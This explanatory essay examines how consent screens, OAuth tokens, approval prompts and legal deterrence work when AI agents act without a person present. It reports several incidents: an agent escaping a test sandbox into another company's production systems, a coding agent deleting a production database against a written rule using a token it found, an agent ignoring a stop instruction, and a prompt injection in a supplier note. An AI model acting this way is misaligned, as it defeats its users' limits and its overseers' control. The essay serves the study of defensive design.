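# Controls that assume a human operator, and how they fare when AI agents act alone

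## What does it mean for a rule to assume a human operator?

Controls are the rules, procedures and technical barriers that limit what people may do when they use computers, spend money or sign contracts, or that make them answer for it afterwards. For example, a company asks visitors to its website to accept its terms, a bank checks that the person paying is the cardholder, and a court hearing a fraud case asks what the defendant knew. Many controls date from a time when only people could take the actions they govern. Some of these assume a human operator, meaning that they work only because a person supplies something the written rule leaves out, such as hesitation before a large payment or fear of a fine. AI agents can now browse, order, sign up and pay with nobody present, so it matters in practice which controls depend on a person.

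### AI agents and unattended runs

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps with tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent in engineering terms as one or more generative AI models plus surrounding software, called scaffolding, that lets the models use tools and take "discretionary actions".

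Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses four criteria for inclusion instead of a single definition. A system must work with little oversight, pursue a broad objective through its own plan (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things outside itself, and handle vague requests. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify because it changes nothing outside the conversation. A script that reorders printer paper every Monday does not qualify either, because it cannot handle a request its programmer did not foresee.

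In the law of agency, an agent is a person authorised to act for another, the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, which requires the principal to agree that the agent will act for them, and the agent to agree to act under the principal's control. Software does not agree to anything in this sense, so an AI agent is not a legal agent.

Someone using an ordinary program decides on each act, such as choosing the supplier, typing the quantity and pressing the button. Someone using an agent states a goal, and the agent picks the acts. The agent is unattended whenever no person is reviewing its individual steps, so the same agent can be attended at five in the afternoon and unattended at midnight. An unattended agent still has a user, who gives it the task; a deployer, the organisation that puts it to work; and a developer, the company that built the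 model or product. In a small business the user and the deployer are often the same person.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng and colleagues, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator (level 1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) and observer (5). On this scale, the AI Agent Index puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5.

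It is hard to say how much agent activity is unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best usage figures, from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Across the company's public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which suggests that a person was usually involved. But "in some way" is a much weaker condition than review of each step, Claude did the classifying, and the figures cover one company's models. The figures are also ageing. When NIST launched a standards programme for agents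 in 2026, it described agents as able to work autonomously for hours and to shop for goods.

### Seven things a person supplies

A human function is something that a control implicitly relies on a person to provide. Seven recur: a person initiates the act, intends it, agrees to terms, can be found and named, pays attention, is slow and costly to multiply, and fears sanctions.

Few rules state the assumption that a human initiates an action, because it is so basic. With a chatbot, as Staufer and colleagues note, harm often occurs when a user acts on the output, for instance by deploying malicious code the model wrote. An agent can do the harmful thing directly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the assumption of a human actor in regulatory frameworks that treat AI systems as static artifacts whose impact is "necessarily mediated by human users".

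The law often relies explicitly on intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, list free speech, copyright and criminal law among the fields where liability depends on what the actor intended, and warn that such rules might shield the use of software from liability because the software has no intentions in the human sense. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that liability in British law also often depends on what someone expected, knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of state of mind. These work well enough for judging the people who use the software, but are harder to apply to the software itself because negligence law usually compares conduct with that of a "reasonable person", which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out is also a human-centred construct.

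A contract binds people because they agreed to it. AI systems have no legal personality, the standing to hold rights and duties, and Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), concludes that they therefore cannot give legal assent. Some statutes already address contracts made by machines without human review. Even so, when an agent clicks "accept", any resulting agreement must be someone else's.

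Courts and trading partners also need to know who answers for an action. Attribution, the linking of an action to the responsible person or organisation, used to take almost no extra effort when humans or companies acted. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, among them the Roman *universitas*, the corporation and the Hindu idol, have worked through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". AI agents act without having legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the responsible post. Most of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not even disclose to outsiders by default that they are AI.

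A warning is useful only if someone pays attention to it, and in an unattended run nobody does. Attention may also decline when a person is present. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the capacities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier work about automation, so it gives a reason to expect this effect in people who supervise agents, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

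Many rules would look different if people could fill in ten thousand forms a night, though no statute specifies how fast a person can fill them in. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such barriers "latent structural constraints". Unlike a fence, which is an explicit constraint, the days it takes to copy a paper register by hand are a latent one, and they protect the people listed in it even though nobody designed them to. Agents remove the labour, and their operators can run many copies of the same agent. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, speed and scale raise the risk by themselves, even if an agent is no better than a person at any single harmful act. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to science, whose institutions developed around work that took researchers time and effort.

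Deterrence is the function that legal scholars have examined most closely. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so the threat of fines or prison does not deter them. He adds that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, which threats do little to correct. Developers could perhaps train agents to care about their own resources, but an agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem agency law exists to manage. Corporations cannot go to prison either, yet fines still influence them because people run them. Penalizing an AI agent's deployer or developer may likewise provide much of the deterrence that penalizing the agent cannot.

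### Holds, weakens or fails

We can use these functions to test any control by supposing that an unattended agent replaces the person, identifying which function is lost, and checking whether the control still does its job. The control holds if it didn't depend on the lost function, or if someone or something else now supplies that function. It weakens if it catches only some of what it used to, and fails if it catches nothing, even if the screen, form or rule is still there.

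A wholesaler's server might reject any order above a customer's credit limit. This limit still works when an AI agent places the order, because the server applies it regardless of who is ordering. An email alert about large orders is less effective at night, because it helps only if somebody reads it before the goods leave the warehouse. An "Are you sure?" pop-up doesn't make an agent pause to reconsider. The agent may well check its order again, but if it does, the reason is its training and not the pop-up.

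Controls like credit limits are common in software, and they can be stricter than any control on people. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary client-server design, in which one machine decides which requests from another it will carry out, addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. It is harder for a program to spend from an account without the password than for an employee to ignore a spending policy.

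A control that needs no human can still fail for ordinary engineering reasons, so it has to be well built. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

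Agents should also be compared with people as they actually behave. Many people accept terms without reading them and dismiss warnings by reflex. If a control already did little when a person was at the keyboard, an agent has not weakened it much.

### A stock order placed overnight

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shop stocked, then goes home. During the night the agent looks for suppliers on websites that use rate limits and bot checks to restrict automated visitors. It finds a new supplier, accepts its terms of service, and connects the shop's inventory account to the supplier's ordering system through a consent screen that lists the connection's scope, meaning the operations it will permit. The agent then orders 400 units when the shop needs 40. The control on this step is an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it,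 unless the owner has switched such prompts off. The agent pays under the rules of the bank and the card network, and audit logs record the steps. In the morning the shop has 360 units too many, and liability law determines who bears the cost. Criminal law would matter only if someone suspected a crime such as fraud, and legal duties of human oversight only if the agent were doing work that legislators have classed as high-risk.

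The example is invented, but Gardhouse and colleagues recount a similar real one. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and finished the month at a loss. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody had hacked it, although customers did talk it into bad deals. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a mistaken order is less likely, but the shop owner still doesn't know which of the controls would catch one.

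### Does the law have a gap?

Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that rules on authority, negligence, consent, record-keeping and liability "assume human conduct". Under these rules, an organisation can explain what happened because a person decided to approve it. If no person is involved at the critical step, it becomes unclear who exercised judgement and who had authority. They also think that harm from agents seldom comes from one defect. The 400 units might result from a combination of misreading the pack size in the supplier's catalogue, a loose instruction from the owner and the lack of a spending limit. Artzt and deVadoss propose identifying who delegated authority to the system and attaching legal duties to that choice.

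The opposite view is that a person or company is always responsible for what the software does, so its autonomy creates no legal gap. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the current American restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews her article with approval and infers that the tool's capacity to operate independently is legally irrelevant. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports a compatible conclusion from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce found in July 2026 that contract, negligence and other established concepts can generally deal with harm from AI. On this view, the owner is responsible for the overnight order because the owner chose the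 agent, gave it the means to pay and went home. TechRadar's contributor, a security adviser, would add that unexpected behaviour by the software is no defence.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper take a position between these two, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools". They say a natural or legal person must ultimately be liable, but whether liability requires fault should depend on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system was.

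The no-gap view is persuasive where the owner is known and the claim is civil, but its reach is limited. The Taskforce's statement in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted, covers only non-deliberate harms in private law, and the security adviser concedes that crimes of intent are more difficult. The view also assumes that somebody can find the person responsible. Seán Boddy and colleagues, in the abstract posted as Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), locate the gap in cases where the principal is obscured or doesn't exist. They propose a "digital collar" that would identify an agent's principal.

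Much of the disagreement disappears when each control is considered separately. The no-gap argument concerns who answers for an act afterwards. Artzt and deVadoss also discuss consent and human review, which have to work before or during the act. A court could easily hold the shop owner to the invoice for all 400 units even if nothing between the supplier's home page and the payment could have stopped the order.

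## What does a user's consent cover when the agent chooses the steps?

The overnight agent connected the shop's inventory account to a supplier's ordering system through a consent screen. Most such screens are part of OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without their password. Many agents access mailboxes, calendars and business software this way. The screen lists operations, and once the person approves them, the program may carry out any of them. With an agent, the person approves the list before anyone knows which steps the agent will take.

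### The consent flow, step by step

Suppose that the owner sets things up in the afternoon, and that the agent itself is the program that wants access. For this case Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's authorization code grant, which runs as follows:

1. The agent's software redirects the owner's browser to the inventory service's authorization server, which issues access credentials.
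2. The owner logs in there, out of the agent's sight, ideally with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
3. The server shows a consent screen with the agent's name and the scopes it wants, for example `stock.read` and `orders.write`.
4. The owner clicks "Allow", and the server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
5. The agent's software proves its own identity to the server and trades the code for an access token, a string that it attaches to each later request.
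6. The inventory service checks the token on every request and refuses operations outside its scope.

The login and the click assume a person who is present, can prove who they are and has read the list of permissions, but everything after the click works without that person. OAuth servers can issue a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives "user-not-present" situations as a reason to issue one. The scope check still works when the user is absent because the server applies it to every caller, as with the wholesaler's credit limit.

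A consent screen fails if the agent does the clicking. A browser agent working inside the user's logged-in session can press "Allow", which gives the authorization server a valid approval even though nobody has read the list of requested permissions. It is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. A fresh passkey login would usually stop the agent, since a passkey normally needs a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, but many services skip the login when the browser already has a session.

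### Scopes list operations and leave out purposes

Jones and colleagues' standard defines a scope as a list of strings separated by spaces, and each service decides what its own strings mean. One of their sample tokens has the scope "orders profile history". The scope `orders.write` doesn't record that the owner wanted the shop stocked, or how many units the shop needed, so it permits an order for 40 units, an order for 400, or an order for the wrong product.

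This was a smaller problem with ordinary apps, because a developer had fixed the steps in advance and users could roughly guess from the app what its access was for. A calendar app that requests calendar access will probably use it for scheduling. South describes a button click in such software as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent may instead have to work out what the user has authorised from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice note.

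Somebody or something therefore has to turn the task into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect the agent to translate it into specific access requests in a planning step, before it asks for any token. How to do this is outside the scope of their draft. That is a large omission, because the owner's consent is only as good as the translation. South proposes that an AI model translate plain instructions, such as "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data", into formal rules that the system then enforces strictly. The rules would still limit an agent that later misread the instruction. But someone has to decide which files count as confidential, and the system would strictly enforce any errors in the translation too.

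More detailed permissions help with part of this. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, replaces the short strings with structured descriptions, so a token can cover only one particular transfer. The owner could use it to cap an order at £250, but it couldn't express whether the shop needed the goods.

### Acting as the user or for the user

An agent with a token may appear to the supplier either as the owner or as itself. Jones and colleagues call the first arrangement impersonation: the agent has the user's rights within some defined context, and whoever receives the token is, as far as they can tell, dealing with the user. Under delegation the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone can see that it is acting for someone else. A delegation token for the shop might contain the following:

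```
{
  "sub": "owner@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "stock-agent.example" },
  "aud": "https://supplier.example",
  "scope": "stock.read orders.write"
}
```

The `sub` field (subject) names the user, `act` (actor) names the agent, and `aud` (audience) names the service that should accept the token. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token rather than a delegation token. Software gets either kind through token exchange, in which it hands one token to an authorization server and receives another. If the request includes proof of the user's identity but not the agent's, the result can only be an impersonation token. The standard permits both kinds and leaves the choice to whoever runs the server.

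An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life. A cruder practice is to give the agent the user's own password or session cookie, which lets it do everything the user can. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) treats this as the most pressing security threat from agents today. Members of its drafting group reported private equity firms whose assistants log in to email and document systems with partners' credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports come from practitioners, not a survey, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

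The main problem borrowed credentials pose for consent is that the user cannot agree to give the agent only part of their access. Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that an agent inside the user's session cannot have less access than the user who launched it. With delegation, the supplier could accept orders of any size from the owner but only small ones from the owner's agent. Delegation also leaves a better record of who acted, but it does not by itself narrow the permissions, and a token that names the agent can still allow far too much.

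### When one approval isn't enough

South finds that OAuth already works well for an agent that uses one organisation's tools while its user is present. The whitepaper's harder cases involve agents that use tools from more than one organisation or act while the user is away.

An agent can make too many calls for a user to review each one. Suppose a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to maximise clicks, and within seconds it makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and move money. If each call needed approval, the analyst would soon be approving by reflex. South's alternative is to set limits in advance, such as a budget and a list of approved targets, and have the service that receives the calls enforce them. South acknowledges that this conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its task needs.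 A flexible agent might need almost anything, so a grant wide enough to avoid interruptions will also cover acts that nobody considered when approving it. It is hard to see a general way around this, and how wide the grant should be depends on how much damage the agent could do.

Tasks can also outlast the session in which the user approved them. South's example is an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. A token tied to the manager's login would expire long before the agent finished. The whitepaper recommends giving the agent its own durable identity and a way to reach a person when something unusual comes up, such as a signing bonus above the normal limit. It suggests using CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID standard that sends the request to the person's phone while the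 agent continues with other work. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend CIBA, but they note that it fits poorly when the agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

A durable identity is also worth stealing, because a thief could use it for weeks. The usual solution is to keep the identity but renew its tokens often. The OpenID Foundation's group recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes, yet its members have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use.

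Agents that serve several people raise a different problem, since OAuth assumes one user per grant. South imagines a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a team's chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the CFO can, and it may put a salary into an answer that the whole channel sees. The CFO's consent was valid and the agent stayed within its scope. To prevent such leaks, the agent would have to use only data that every channel member is allowed to see, and there is no standard way to work out which data that is.

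### Narrowing authority along a chain of agents

Agents also pass work to other agents, and the authority has to travel with the work. South calls this recursive delegation, and the safeguard is scope attenuation, which means that each agent passes on less authority than it holds, or at most the same. Suppose the shop's stock agent hands the search for a supplier to a buying agent, which hands the final purchase to a checkout agent:

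| Holder | Operations allowed | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Everything in the account | None | Never |
| Stock agent | Read sales, read stock, place orders | £1,000 | 6 a.m. |
| Buying agent | Read stock, place orders | £400 | 2 a.m. |
| Checkout agent | Place orders with one supplier | £250 | After ten minutes |

When one agent delegates to another, the next agent should receive only the operations that it requests and the delegating agent already holds. Its spending limit can't be higher than the delegating agent's, and its permissions can't expire later. If the checkout agent asks for the sales history, it gets nothing, because the buying agent never had access to it. At £5 a unit, the 40 units the shop needs cost £200, so the order goes through. The mistaken order for 400 units costs £2,000, which is above every agent's limit, so it fails even though nobody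 has noticed the mistake, but an order for 40 units of the wrong product would still go through.

With token exchange, each agent goes back to the authorization server for a narrower token. The standard allows narrowing but does not require it, so the table is accurate only if the server's policy refuses wider requests. Money limits are also hard to express in plain scope strings and need something like Rich Authorization Requests. South describes two alternative token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This is faster and needs no central server, but it makes tokens harder to cancel.

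Cancelling access is awkward even with a central server. Suppose the owner revokes the stock agent's access at 1 a.m. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a token exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. The buying agent's token may therefore keep working until 2 a.m. unless the services have another way to share the revocation, such as the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID protocol through which services notify each other of security events. South also suggests limiting a credential to a set number of uses. A checkout token valid for only one order would limit the damage even if the revocation came late.

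The supplier at the end of the chain may want to know who was in it. A token can show this by nesting one `act` field inside another, with the checkout agent outermost and the stock agent innermost. But the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". So a supplier that distrusted the buying agent could see its name but would have to ignore it when deciding on access.

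### A token wider than its task: PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written about a day later, gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It then searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.

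Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production volumes. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the data and apparently its backups. The project's written instructions included a rule against the agent running destructive commands. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of them.

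Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and confirms the main facts, but disagrees with Crane about token scopes. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the steps for creating one didn't make this choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to the staging environment would have saved the database. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these limits control which part of an account a token reaches, not which operations it allows, so none of them matches "domains only". Railway's OAuth option offers more detailed permissions, but the company designed it for third-party apps.

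Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Railway's dashboard, which people used, had long held deletions for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but its API carried them out at once. Abdelwahab describes the old assumption: "A human running a CLI command knows why they're running it." Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API, where it works whether a person or an agent sends the request.

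The case also shows the limits of better consent screens, because the agent never asked for access and instead used a credential that somebody had left where it could find it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft would bar language models from accessing credentials, and it rejects long-lived static keys as a way to identify agents. A token that named the agent in an `act` field would have helped little, since Railway's server would still have deleted the volume.

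### Can an agent give data-protection consent?

An OAuth approval gives a program technical access, whereas consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one of six legal grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. Organisations often don't need consent. For example, a supplier can use the owner's name and address to deliver an order because the contract requires it. Consent matters for extras such as advertising cookies, which a browser agent is asked to accept on almost every site it visits.

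The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the wishes of the person whose data it is, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. An agent's click can therefore count, if at all, only as carrying out a choice its user has already made, and the instruction "keep the shop stocked" includes no choice about advertising. The owner also wasn't informed in any useful sense, because the agent had not yet found the supplier when she gave the instruction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2019 *Planet49* case that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent because it does not show an active choice by the user. A click from software that accepts every prompt to reach the next page doesn't show one either.

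The closest guidance from regulators comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Its 2020 guidelines accept that people might consent through browser settings, provided that the settings meet the GDPR's usual conditions, including a separate choice for each purpose and the names of the organisations that will process the data. The guidelines do not deal with AI agents, but one can infer by analogy that a detailed instruction that names a company and states a purpose might be valid consent, and that an instruction to accept everything would not be.

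Refusing consent is much easier to delegate than giving it, because a refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed. An agent told to reject all optional cookies can do so without legal difficulty. Accepting also causes problems later. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and the owner can hardly withdraw forty consents she doesn't know about. The website must be able to demonstrate that consent was valid, which it can't easily do if the agent was impersonating her. And if the inventory account contains customers' details, neither the owner nor the agent can consent on the customers' behalf.

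### Which redesigns are in use

Agents have set off a rush of proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts aimed at its OAuth working group. An individual draft is one that the group has not adopted, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The proposals that matter most for consent have reached very different stages:

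| Mechanism | What it adds | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Narrower tokens and the `act` field | Published standard (2020) |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions in place of short strings | Published standard (2023) |
| CIBA | Approval on a separate device | Published OpenID standard |
| Identity chaining | Carries the user's identity and authority between organisations | Approved, awaiting publication |
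| Transaction tokens | Tie a token to the details of one transaction | Working-group draft |
| Actor profile | One consistent way to name the acting agent | Individual draft |
| Transaction authorization challenge | Lets a service demand approval for one operation | Individual draft |

Companies don't always adopt published standards. Duende, the identity-software company where DeCock works, supports token exchange in its server but was still considering Rich Authorization Requests in August 2026. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block already runs a production system that combines OAuth with workload identity, which gives each piece of software its own short-lived, verifiable credentials. Microsoft and Okta sell identity products for agents, though South found that different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited degree.

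Identity chaining is the new piece closest to completion; its specification was in the publication queue in August 2026. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how software trades a token from its own organisation for a short-lived grant, which another organisation's server then exchanges for a token of its own. In the working group's email thread of the same name (2026), Aaron Parecki reported that Okta had built the first organisation's half, and WSO2, another identity vendor, said its server had the parts needed for such chains.

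Naming the agent consistently is further off. Token exchange has had the `act` field since 2020, but McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards do not define a consistent way to use it across token types. Two organisations could both support delegation and still fail to recognise each other's agents.

The transaction authorization challenge is most relevant to the overnight order. DeCock's example is an agent about to wire $5,000. Today an agent with a suitable token can just send the request. Under the draft, the bank could refuse and return a signed description of the transfer, which the agent couldn't alter undetected. The agent would pass the description to an authorization server, which would find the right person or compliance process to approve the transfer and then issue a token for that transfer alone. Many agents already ask their users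 for confirmation, but the bank can't verify that anyone answered. With the challenge, the bank decides when approval is necessary and can check that it was given. Signed mandates in newer payment protocols are meant to do much the same.

A supplier or an inventory service could use the same method for unusually large orders. The order for 400 units would then wait until the owner woke up, as would any legitimate order above the threshold. Purpose remains the least developed part of consent. The IETF working group's document list, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, includes an individual draft from April 2026 that would add "intent" to Rich Authorization Requests, but no published OAuth standard on the list is devoted to recording why a user granted access.

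## Does asking a person to approve each action still work?

The draft transaction challenge would have a bank ask a person about one unusual transfer, but many agents ask their users for approval all day. When an agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, the software around it holds the action and shows the user an approval prompt that describes it. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop.

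The software has to hold each action until a person approves it, because telling the agent to wait may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An approval step in the software would have kept the messages until she clicked to allow their deletion.

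An approval prompt also stops an unattended agent, since nothing happens until someone clicks. But catching a mistake depends on that person's attention. The shop owner might find thirty prompts waiting at breakfast, including the order for 400 units, and she may miss the wrong quantity if she doesn't read them closely.

People who are asked to approve many actions tend to stop reading the prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. The AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than their overseers can review, and warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

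### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest recent experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which was testing its own product. The company wanted to replace most prompts in Claude Code with a form of automated review it calls auto mode, in which a second model, instead of a person, checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) both reports the results and announces the switch.

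A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

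Anthropic reports that auto mode alone caught 800 commands and that people alone caught 6. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. The testers rarely caught what auto mode missed. They refused only 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6.

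An engineer working on a live database would probably do better than 13.6%, because the paid testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands each side stopped in the experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. But in the company's separate tests on its employees' ordinary work, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions, so the 89% is unlikely to come from indiscriminate blocking.

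Data from real use show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own modes, so some of the gap may reflect different kinds of work.

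### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative.

Users often reject a plan because they want the job done differently, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, people evidently do read plans and object to them when they are asked once per task about something they understand. The shop owner can judge "order 400 units from a new supplier for £2,000" more easily than a string of requests to the supplier's server. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

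Developers report more careful habits than Anthropic's experiment found. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so some people may be saving their attention for riskier requests.

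That strategy relies on an honest description of the action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put 303 people through scenarios in which an attacker had taken over the agent and used it to deceive them. Only 8.6% noticed, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more susceptible than others. An attacker could also deliberately flood a reviewer with prompts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect to see this tactic.

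### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

A user can read an accurate approval prompt carefully and still lack the facts to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway, the agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The prompt doesn't show that the file contains raw rows, so the user can't tell that sending it would break the summary-only rule.

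A per-order spending limit has a similar weakness. If the checkout agent may spend £250 on each order, it can place ten orders of 40 units, each costing £200 in total. Each approval prompt would show the quantity the shop needs, but the shop would end up with 400 units.

Hossain and colleagues' remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact pending action and states its combined effect in one sentence. In the invoice case, the user reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The screen links to the recorded events behind the statement. The facts come from a monitor that records the agent's operations and tracks which files derive from which, not from the agent's own account.

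In a test of the ledger, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge six legitimate and six malicious requests. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's restriction and a chronological log of earlier events. With the ledger, which contains the same facts as the log but connects them, the rate was 24.2%.

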